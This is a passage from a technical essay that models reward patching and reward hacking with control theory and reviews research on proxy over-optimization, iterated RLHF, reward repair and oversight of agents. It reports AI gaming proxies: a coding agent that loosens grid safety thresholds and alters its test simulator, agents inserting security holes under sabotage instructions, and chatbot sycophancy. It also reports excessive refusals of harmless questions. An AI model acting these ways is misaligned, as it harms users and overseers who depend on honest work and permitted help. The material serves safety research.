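The safe distance $r_T$ is smaller than $r$ because the optimizer has already moved when the new proxy takes over, so the chosen attributes must remain more sensitive than the omitted ones over the whole distance. In the example, this condition can first fail about 4.47 units from the start, where revenue becomes as sensitive as well-being. If the optimizer moves half a unit per day, the review interval and the dead time together must not exceed 8.9 days. If a patch takes 6 days to act, people must review the proxy at least every 2.9 days. If it takes 9 days, even continuous review is too slow.

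The safe distance also shrinks as the state improves. The table assumes that revenue and engagement stay equal, as do diversity and well-being.

| $A$ and $B$ | $C$ and $D$ | Utility | Safe distance $r_T$ | Longest $\delta+T$ at half a unit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 4.47 | 8.9 days |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 | 2.44 | 4.9 days |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 | 1.30 | 2.6 days |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 | none |

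With a dead time of 6 days, the guarantee holds only until utility reaches about 18.2. To extend it, developers would have to either slow the optimizer as the state improves or pause training from each review until the new proxy takes effect. With a pause, the optimizer does not move during the dead time, so $T$ drops out of the condition.

This limit resembles a car's stopping distance more than a delay margin. The car's speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time must be less than the clear road ahead. A delay margin depends on the gain and concerns oscillations that late corrections sustain, whereas the safe-distance condition contains no gain, and utility can fall without oscillation because the optimizer goes too far in one direction.

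Oscillation can still occur if people continue after the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose they watch continuously and switch the proxy to whichever of the two pairs of attributes is scarcer, with a dead time of 6 days. If the optimizer moves half a unit per day, the state swings 3 units to either side of the best point, and utility dips from 20 to 19.1. The swings don't grow, because the optimizer's speed is fixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports oscillating performance with a retrained reward model, but attributes it to the difficulty of learning the reward.

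*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a related idea, "control lag", which occurs when the interval between consequential changes to AI systems is shorter than the time people need to respond. According to the paper, such a lag doesn't by itself show that safeguards fail, partly because the size of the changes also matters. In the condition above, that size enters through the speed $v$.

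### What people would have to know

The guarantee assumes that people see the whole state at each review. But the designers in the example left well-being out of the proxy because it was hard to measure, and now they have to notice when it becomes scarce. An occasional survey might be enough for that, even if it could not supply a score for every recommendation, but the time it takes would add to $T$.

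People also have to know which attributes are most sensitive. A referee objected, in the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that calculating this requires the true utility function, which people could then use as the reward. The objection is strong, though perhaps not decisive. The theorem needs a ranking of attributes and a utility function accurate near the current state, and people can often tell what has been neglected without being able to write down everything they value.

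Another referee compared the guarantee to walking uphill in sufficiently small steps, which always leads higher. The comparison makes the result easy to believe, but developers need to know how small the steps have to be, which the guarantee doesn't specify. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimizing a proxy turns harmful. This is too pessimistic for some laboratory settings, since Gao and colleagues correctly extrapolated one of their over-optimization curves. But they measured the true score with a gold reward model, which developers don't have.

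Finally, people must always be able to replace the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the optimizer must not hinder them. Even a cooperative optimizer can act faster than people can review its work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), human review teams are small relative to the activity they oversee, and a surge of alerts could overwhelm them while AI agents keep working at machine speed. The dead time $T$ would then grow when the optimizer is moving fastest.

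These time limits would disappear if the optimizer could keep every omitted attribute constant. Each gain in the proxy would then be a gain in utility, and a late update would only delay progress. Starting from $A=B=1$ and $C=D=7$, the optimizer could first balance revenue against diversity and then engagement against well-being, reaching the maximum of 20 in two rounds. But the referee who questioned how people could calculate the sensitivities also pointed out that the world changes by itself. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the optimizer would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

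### Why delay barely affects the average loss

A result from 2026 makes delayed feedback look much less dangerous. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let several weaker AI overseers restrain a stronger agent. In each round, the agent proposes actions, among them a baseline action that the theory assumes to be harmless, such as doing nothing. The method chooses the action with the highest value of

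$$U-\lambda\Delta.$$

Here $U$ is the agent's own score for the action, unlike the human utility above. $\Delta$ measures how far the overseers' ratings of the action differ from their ratings of the baseline, and $\lambda$ is the level of caution. After each action, the method observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

The target $\alpha$ is the average loss that people are willing to accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. If each loss becomes known at most $D$ rounds late, the average loss up to round $t$ is at most

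$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+D+1}{t+1},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the initial level of caution and $\bar\lambda$ the level at which the method always chooses the baseline. Delay therefore adds only $D/(t+1)$ to the bound. With a delay of 100 rounds, that is 0.1 after about 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after about 10,000. Over the whole run, the delay allows at most $D$ additional units of loss, however long the agent operates.

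Delay does little damage here because too much caution is harmless. If late feedback pushes $\lambda$ far above the necessary level, the agent falls back on the baseline. In reward repair, an excessive patch can create a new fault, so the only obvious equivalents are pausing training or restoring an earlier model.

The bound still allows oscillation. Suppose an agent has only two actions, the harmless baseline and one that always causes a loss of 1, $\alpha$ is 5%, and every loss becomes known 100 rounds late. When caution falls just below the threshold, the agent starts to cause harm and continues at least until the feedback arrives. By then so many losses are pending that caution rises far above the threshold and takes a long time to come down. The agent settles into a cycle of about 105 harmful rounds followed by about 2,000 harmless ones, for an average loss of about 5%, consistent with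 the theorem's bound.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software tasks. In each task, the agent's most thorough solution had a 50% chance of coming with an instruction to insert a security hole. With a target of 5%, the method accepted a sabotaged solution in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% without oversight. It solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% for the baseline and 29.0% without oversight. The controller learned each outcome immediately, so the results support the basic method but not the claim about delay.

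### Why a good average does not exclude a catastrophe

No single loss in this method can exceed 1, so an irreversible disaster counts no more than any other complete failure. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most guarantees in online learning concern the sum of an agent's results, so they allow arbitrarily bad mistakes as long as the average shortfall tends to zero. To avoid catastrophe, an agent has to get through every round, and its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of getting through each one. If each of 1,000 actions independently carries a 0.1% risk of irreparable harm, the chance of avoiding harm throughout is only about 37%.

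A guarantee that compares an agent only with the best it could still do can hide irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one wrong move traps the agent in a terrible state forever. Under such a guarantee, the trapped agent counts as successful because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

Plaut and colleagues propose that the agent ask a human mentor before it acts in an unfamiliar situation. They prove that this can't work in general, because an agent that asks less and less often may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the agent can learn the mentor's way of acting from a limited class of possibilities, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, both its total added risk and its rate of asking tend to zero. Because the agent asks first, a slow answer delays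 the action instead of arriving after the harm.

The safe-distance condition applies to each interval separately, so a single unsafe interval violates it even if the average distance is safe. It assumes that the optimizer's speed is limited.

### An optimizer that is too capable to correct in time

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines an agent without such a limit. The agent knows its environment well and immediately adopts whatever policy maximizes a fixed proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. In the paper's example, a coding agent for an electricity company earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates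 a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

They agree that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they have identified it. Their objection is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They support it with a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain:

$$\text{information}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{required performance}\,\|\,\text{performance with an arbitrary reward}\big).$$

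Here $p$ is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it aimed for the outcome it is most likely to achieve. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is large when optimizing an arbitrary reward almost never gives an acceptable result. The factor $1/p$ reflects the need for alternatives, since a proxy that identifies only one good outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it.

Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, $p$ is one in a billion and designers want an acceptable result at least half the time. In the simplest version of the model, the bound on the required information is then 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. The argument therefore holds only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer. Marklund and colleagues think they are, but don't estimate how rare. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the agent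 no information about any other. They relax this assumption only for groups of outcomes that all have the same value.

Under the safe-distance condition, their agent has unlimited speed, so it leaves any safe neighbourhood in a single step. No review interval is short enough, and a patch after the blackout comes too late. Their remedy is to limit how far the agent can move. They prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with very little information still gives better results than an uninformed policy if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that policy. The penalty has the same form as the one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

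Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy continually, but they leave open when this would avert a catastrophe. Updating would work only if people learned of a failure while they could still reverse it.

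## Patch strength, patch delay and what experiments show

A penalty that keeps a policy close to a reference policy limits how far the policy can go wrong between corrections and makes the corrections less likely to overshoot. The amount of delay the penalty allows depends on the strength of the patches, and a two-variable model gives a rough formula for this relationship. The model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real training run.

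### Two equations for patching

Suppose a chatbot's answers are too long. Let $x$ be their excess length in percent, with negative values for answers that are too short. Let $w$ be the weight that the proxy reward gives to length, measured from the weight at which answers would end up the right length. With time in weeks,

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=a\,w(t)-c\,x(t),\qquad\frac{dw(t)}{dt}=-k\,x(t-T).$$

The first equation describes the policy. Training lengthens answers at a rate of $a$ for each unit of weight, and the penalty pulls the length back at the rate $c$. The second equation describes the designers, who lower the weight while answers look too long and raise it while they look too short. They base each change on what the length was $T$ weeks earlier.

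Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2x(t)}{dt^2}+c\,\frac{dx(t)}{dt}+ak\,x(t-T)=0.$$

Without delay, this is the equation of a mass bouncing on a spring, with $c$ as the friction. If $c$ is zero, the swings never die out, even when patches act immediately. The designers keep lowering the reward's weight on length until answers are the right length, so the weight is at its lowest at that moment and training keeps shortening the answers.

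For a short delay, $x(t-T)$ is roughly $x(t)-T\,dx/dt$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}+(c-akT)\,\frac{dx}{dt}+ak\,x=0.$$

The delay cancels part of the friction. The swings die out as long as some friction remains, which requires

$$T<\frac{c}{ak}.$$

The exact limit comes from following a wave around the loop. A wave of frequency $\omega$ returns at $ak/(\omega\sqrt{\omega^2+c^2})$ times its original size. It lags by a quarter of a cycle because the designers add up their corrections, by $\arctan(\omega/c)$ because the policy responds gradually, and by $\omega T$ because of the delay. With $\omega_c$ for the crossover frequency, the loop is stable if

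$$T<\frac{\arctan(c/\omega_c)}{\omega_c}.$$

With $c=0.5$ per week and $ak=0.25$, the short-delay formula gives a delay limit of 2 weeks and the exact formula gives 2.30. At $ak=0.5$, they give 1 week and 1.08. The short-delay formula is always cautious, because the exact limit is longer, by a factor of at most $\pi/2$.

Suppose answers start out 10% too long and $ak=0.25$. If patches act immediately, answers become 1.6% too short before settling. With a one-week delay, they become about 4.5% too short. A three-week delay is past the stability limit, so the swings grow. Answers are 13.5% too short in week 11 and almost 18% too long in week 20, and each full cycle is about 1.7 times as large as the last.

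### What the parameters mean

One unit of weight eventually lengthens answers by $a/c$, at which point training and the penalty balance. A week's patches therefore remove a fraction $ka/c$ of the excess the designers observed, once they have taken full effect. The delay in weeks multiplied by this fraction must stay below about 1, so a team whose weekly patches eventually remove half of the excess can tolerate a delay of about two weeks.

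Faster training raises $a$ and $c$ together, so it has little effect on this limit. A weaker penalty lowers $c$ alone, which makes every patch stronger even if the designers don't change how they patch. A stronger penalty makes the loop more stable, but it also restrains the improvements training is meant to produce.

Developers choose $k$ and can read $T$ from their records. They would have to measure $a/c$, for example by changing a weight slightly and waiting to see how far the trait moves.

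The designers could also recalculate the weight at each review, setting $w=-K\,x(t-T)$ without adding to earlier patches. The policy then behaves like the plants that recover by themselves, and no delay makes the loop unstable if $aK$ is below $c$. However, a correction this weak leaves more than half of the excess caused by any constant pressure towards long answers.

### How much a reference policy helps

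The parameter $c$ has some experimental support. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy produces. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their tasks is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow on a highway. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes as long as every car drives as a human would. In training, the autonomous cars learned to block an on-ramp, which let highway traffic move freely but left the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely.

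Their theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward $R$ when the policy moves away from the base policy:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, if the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If the proxy rises by less than 0.6 standard deviations, the true reward is not guaranteed to rise.

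The table shows the true reward (higher is better) that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in five tasks. The usual penalty compares only action probabilities, while their alternative also compares the situations that the policy reaches. For the chatbot, which answers in a single step, the last two columns differ only in the formula for the divergence.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
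|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the policy did worse than the base policy in every task. The usual penalty prevented a collapse but did not really improve results in the pandemic and insulin tasks. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the base policy, but over thousands of steps the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. In the two-variable model, $c$ would be small here even though the penalty on each action looks strong. AI agents that take many steps could have the same problem.

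These numbers are a best case for penalties, because the table uses whichever penalty strength gave the highest true reward, and developers can't choose it that way. The theorem also requires the correlation $r$, which they could estimate only from a sample of reliable judgements. Staying close to the base policy also limits the possible gains. In the pandemic task, training directly on the true reward reached −2.65, far better than any penalty. The proxy stayed fixed in all these experiments, so they didn't test the effects of patch strength or delay.

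### Four rounds of new judgements

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers do replace the proxy. They ran four consecutive rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, picked the better one. They trained a new reward model on these choices, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

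The most reliable method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. Most methods improved little after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

Using only the latest comparisons was worse than pooling but still much better than a single round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original exceeded about 200 nats. With restarts and fresh comparisons, the score stayed positive even at such distances.

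Pooling probably helps more by adding data than by preserving what the reward model learned about old exploits. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest round's set. When Wolf and colleagues drew a sample of constant size from all four rounds, it did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

The restarts made a large difference. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round had a newly trained reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Starting each round partway back towards the previous starting point improved results on average, but the runs that had over-optimized most still did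 not recover.

In the two-variable model, a restart sets $x$ back to its value under the reference policy, so policy errors cannot build up over several rounds. The failures to recover do not occur in this model, because a correct weight always brings the policy back eventually. In the experiment, a better reward model was sometimes not enough to bring the policy back, so a late patch can fail even if it is exactly right.

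The simulated judgements arrived immediately and described the current policy, so the experiment compares kinds of patches but doesn't test the effect of delay. It could test delay with a small change, by training each reward model on answers from the policy of one or two rounds earlier and checking whether the gold score begins to swing.

### Correcting only what the proxy got wrong

The designers in the two-variable model adjust a single number. A real reward covers many behaviours, and a patch aimed at one of them can damage others that were fine. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method proposed in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tries to prevent this. It keeps the designers' proxy and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

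$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $a$ an action and $s'$ the situation that follows, which together make up one transition. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and runs both this policy and a reference policy. People then say which of two runs is better. The correction minimizes a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{D^-}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right].$$

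Each $\tau$ is a run, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along it.

- The first term is the ordinary loss for learning from comparisons.
- The second covers pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly, and discourages any change to their reward.
- The third covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and discourages changes to the better run only. The cheapest way to fix the ranking is then to lower the reward of the worse run.

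The paper illustrates the benefit with a choice among many actions, say 100. The proxy ranks a bad action first and the best action second, and the reference policy takes a mediocre one. A single comparison shows that the mediocre action is better than the bad one. The method then lowers only the bad action's reward, so the next policy picks the best action. Finding the same fault by comparing actions at random would take 50 comparisons on average.

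The example suits the method because the proxy already ranked the best action second. The paper also gives a counterexample. Once the policy beats the reference policy, the proxy ranks the two correctly and the loss resists further changes, even if a better action exists. The theory therefore guarantees only that, with unlimited noiseless comparisons, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy.

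The experiments used four of the tasks in the table above, excluding the chatbot. Each round took 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. After two rounds, the method outperformed all its rivals in three tasks and, in the traffic task, matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. It ended up better than the reference policy in all four tasks.

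The loss contributed much of this. With the ordinary comparison loss alone, results were lower and less stable in every task. The reference policy wins most early comparisons, so the ordinary loss raises the reward for whatever that policy did, and the next policy copies that behavior.

The comparisons came from the true reward, with some random errors, and each result averages only three runs. In the insulin task, the repaired reward also stopped working when a new policy trained on it for much longer than the policies had during repair. One would expect this from the over-optimization curves, and it means developers should test a patch with as much training as they plan to use.

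### Oscillation without a correction delay

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also gives the clearest laboratory report of oscillation. In several tasks, the rival methods' true performance fell, rose and fell again as they received more comparisons. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, one rival method had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, although only the first visit waters it, so the resulting policy stayed at a single tomato.

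A late correction can't explain these swings. Comparisons arrived without delay, and every round trained the reward from scratch and restarted the policy from either the reference policy or random settings. Only the collection of comparisons carried over between rounds, not $x$ or $w$, so the loop in the two-variable model did not exist.

The paper's explanation is that small changes in the reward can cause large changes in what the policy does. In the two-variable model, this corresponds to a very large $a/c$. Wolf and colleagues identify the same difficulty. They cite a theorem that repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only a little. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition. So when performance jumps up and down after successive patches, delay may not be the cause,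 and if it isn't, waiting longer between patches won't help.

### From flattery to coldness and back

Deployed systems are harder to judge because reversals can have several causes. A reversal can be part of a repeated cycle, in which corrections keep driving the same trait back and forth across its target. It can also come from a single overshoot, in which the trait crosses the target once and then settles, or from developers changing their aims.

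The tone of ChatGPT is the most tempting candidate for a cycle. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. In August it launched GPT-5, and many users complained that it was cold. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* that the company reinstated GPT-4o just over 24 hours after announcing its retirement. Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. By November, users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, and that complaint led OpenAI to discover the goblins. Flattery in April, coldness in August and overfamiliarity in November would make one full cycle of about seven months.

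But there is no series of measurements behind these dates. Until the April episode, OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and complaints about different models can't be compared on a common scale. GPT-5 was also a new model, not a patched GPT-4o. The reports contain no claim that measures against flattery made GPT-5 cold. Some users had simply become used to GPT-4o's praise.

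The warmer GPT-5 does not look like a large swing back either. In the announcement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI called the changes subtle and gave "Good question" as an example. It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. This was a small patch with a check for the opposite fault, which is the right approach under control theory. Tangermann's headline nevertheless describes the result as more sycophantic, so people disagree even about which way the trait moved.

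OpenAI's aims also changed. After the April episode, the company wrote that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that users would soon be able to adjust the style themselves. With so many users, some will always find a given tone too warm and others too cold. If the louder group changes from one release to the next, the complaints can alternate even if the designers never overcorrect.

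In the goblin episode, mentions of goblins fell and then rose again because GPT-5.5 had missed the fix, not because the fix was too strong. A fall and rise in a graph is therefore not enough to establish a cycle. OpenAI also seems to have taken some care to avoid overcorrecting. When it searched GPT-5.5's training data for other creatures, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

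### Refusals that went too far

Excessive refusals are a more convincing example of overshoot. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a model that refuses less than its predecessor. Users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes declined questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant begins with a long account of what it won't calculate, while GPT-5.3 Instant agrees to help and asks for the arrow's speed and mass.

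The model's system card, a report on its safety tests, gives scores for three successive models. A score of 1 means no answer contained material that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
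| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 |

The self-harm scores rose and then fell partway back, like a small overshoot. The other two rows don't fit that pattern. Scores for non-violent illicit behaviour kept improving while OpenAI relaxed refusals, and scores for sexual content fell below those of both earlier models. OpenAI describes the declines in the self-harm and sexual content scores as regressions, so they were apparently side effects of the change.

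These scores also can't show that GPT-5.2 Instant was too cautious, since a model that refused everything would score 1. The evidence of excess caution comes from user complaints and OpenAI's own examples. OpenAI does not say what caused it. The most likely explanation is a single overshoot, in which OpenAI tightened safety training, the model became too cautious about harmless questions, and OpenAI relaxed the training for the next release. One reversal is not enough to establish a cycle.

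Developers could settle such questions by running the same two tests on every version, one for unsafe answers and one for needless refusals, and recording when each patch took effect. In a cycle, the two error rates would rise alternately, each after patches meant to reduce the other. If developers also wrote down the intended balance before each patch, they could recognize a change of aims.

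## When the reward model and the policy learn at different speeds

In the two-variable patching model, the reward weight keeps changing while the policy is still responding to it. In practice, training is often much faster than patching, so a policy may go through thousands of updates between two patches and finish adapting to one reward before people change it. Some research teams instead update the reward at nearly every training step. The ratio between the speeds of policy and reward updates affects whether the two settle, and sometimes where they settle.

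### A fast learner and a slow one

Two-timescale stochastic approximation is the theory of such pairs. Let $x$ be the fast learner, here the policy, and $y$ the slow one, here the reward. At step $n$, each moves in a direction that depends on both:

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+a_n\left[h(x_n,y_n)+\text{noise}\right],\qquad y_{n+1}=y_n+b_n\left[g(x_n,y_n)+\text{noise}\right].$$

The functions $h$ and $g$ give the update directions, and $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the step sizes. Vivek Borkar proved in 1997 that such a pair of updates converges under certain conditions, and he restates the theorem in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (2024).

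Each learner's step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that it doesn't stop before reaching its target, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The ratio $b_n/a_n$ of the slow learner's step size to the fast learner's must also go to zero. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) gets its best convergence rate when $a_n$ shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$ and $b_n$ as $1/n$. At these rates, if the two step sizes start equal, the slow learner's is a tenth of the fast one's after 1,000 steps and a hundredth after a million.

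Eventually $y$ barely moves while $x$ settles, so we can treat $y$ as a constant and find the point $\lambda(y)$ where $x$ comes to rest. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) compares the fast learner to a subroutine that a programmer would otherwise run almost to completion before every slow step. On the slow learner's timescale, $x$ is always close to $\lambda(y)$, so $y$ follows

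$$\frac{dy}{dt}=g(\lambda(y),\,y).$$

If this equation leads to a single point $y^*$ from every starting point, the pair converges to $(\lambda(y^*),y^*)$. The theorem also needs three other conditions:

- For every fixed $y$, the fast learner has one resting point $\lambda(y)$ and approaches it.
- A small change in $y$ moves $\lambda(y)$ by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- Both variables stay bounded. Researchers usually have to prove this separately, and *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so by showing that the largest slow value so far limits the fast ones.

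The condition on small changes is the doubtful one for reward repair, because a slightly different reward can produce a very different policy. Suppose a chatbot writes the longest answers it can whenever the reward's weight on length is positive, and the shortest whenever it is negative. The answer length it settles on then jumps when the weight crosses zero. If people react to the answers $T$ weeks late when patching the weight, the weight swings around zero with a period of $4T$ weeks. Smaller patches make these swings smaller but don't change their period, so the answers still switch between longest and shortest every $2T$ weeks.

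Borkar's 2024 paper extends the theory to learners without unique resting points. The slow learner then follows an equation that may allow several directions at the same point, and Borkar does not determine which direction the learner takes.

Developers don't usually let the ratio of the slower learner's speed to the faster learner's go to zero, and they may not need to. For problems in which one learner minimizes what the other maximizes, *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves that a fixed ratio gives convergence from starting points near an equilibrium, provided the two speeds differ enough. It also notes that schedules with a vanishing ratio often get stuck in practice.

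### Why two learners can spiral outward

The simplest example of two learners that fail to settle is a game in which one player chooses $x$ to raise the product $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ to lower it. If both move at once with step size $\eta$,

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\eta\,y_n,\qquad y_{n+1}=y_n-\eta\,x_n.$$

This is the patching model in discrete steps, without a penalty or a delay. Training raises the reward by changing the trait $x$, and the designers lower the weight $y$ while the trait is too strong.

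Neither player has a reason to move from $x=y=0$, but they don't get there. Squaring both equations and adding them gives

$$x_{n+1}^2+y_{n+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_n^2+y_n^2).$$

At $\eta=0.1$, the distance from zero grows by 0.5% per step, so it is twelve times as large after 500 steps. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) used this game to explain why it is hard to train one network to generate images while training another to tell them from real ones.

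With infinitely small steps, the players would circle zero at a constant distance. A finite step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. This outward drift is also an effect of delay, because each player holds its last direction for a whole step, which adds half a step of dead time.

Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, give a formula that combines this half step with other delays. If feedback arrives $m$ steps late and each player adds a prediction with weight $n$, the distance grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to

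$$m-n+\tfrac12.$$

In the $xy$ game, the growth per step is roughly $\eta^2$ times this number. At $\eta=0.1$ and without prediction, one step of delay raises the growth per step from 0.5% to about 1.4%.

Without delay, a prediction weight of 1 makes the rate negative, so the players converge. One step of delay makes the rate positive again, so they no longer do. They converge again if the weight exceeds the delay, much as a Smith predictor compensates for dead time, but they then have to take smaller steps. In *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026), the guaranteed time to converge grows with the fifth power of the delay if players predict one step past the delay. If they predict past the delay by half its length, the time grows only slightly faster than the square.

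Those methods assume a fixed, known delay. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption for a broad class of games. When both players use the paper's algorithm, each player's total regret (its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) stays below a bound set by the largest number of feedback signals outstanding at any time. If the opponent plays differently, the bound grows with the number of rounds and the total delay.

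There are simpler changes that work without delay:

- **Taking turns.** If the second player responds to the first player's new move, the distance stays bounded for step sizes below 2, as *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves. The players still circle forever.
- **Unequal speeds.** With step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the growth factor becomes $1+\alpha\beta$, if we rescale the distance suitably. Slowing one player therefore slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. Borkar's theorem doesn't apply, because the fast player has no resting point. If $y$ stays at 1, $x$ grows forever.
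- **Damping.** A penalty that pulls $x$ back towards zero gives the fast player a resting point.

With a penalty of strength $c$, the fast player's rule becomes $x_{n+1}=x_n+\alpha(y_n-c\,x_n)$. For small steps, the spiral shrinks if the slow player's step size $\beta$ is below $c$. At $c=0.05$, two players with step sizes of 0.1 still spiral outward, by about 0.25% per step. Reducing the slow player's step size to 0.01 makes the spiral shrink by 0.2% per step. Unequal speeds help here because they are combined with the penalty. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) gets a similar effect without a penalty, by having the players update in turn and adding a term that pushes against each player's previous move.

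### A policy that settles between patches

In the patching model, training raises the excess $x$ in some trait at the rate $a\,w$, a penalty pulls it back at the rate $c\,x$, and the designers change the reward's weight $w$ at the rate $-k\,x(t-T)$. If the policy settles much faster than the designers change the weight, $x$ stays close to its resting point, $(a/c)\,w$. Substituting this into the designers' rule leaves

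$$\frac{dw(t)}{dt}=-\frac{ak}{c}\,w(t-T).$$

This is the shower equation with gain $ak/c$, so the loop is stable when

$$\frac{akT}{c}<\frac{\pi}{2},$$

and the weight settles without overshooting when $akT/c$ is at most $1/e$. Without delay, any gain works. Timescale separation therefore stops the spiral, but it doesn't get rid of the delay $T$.

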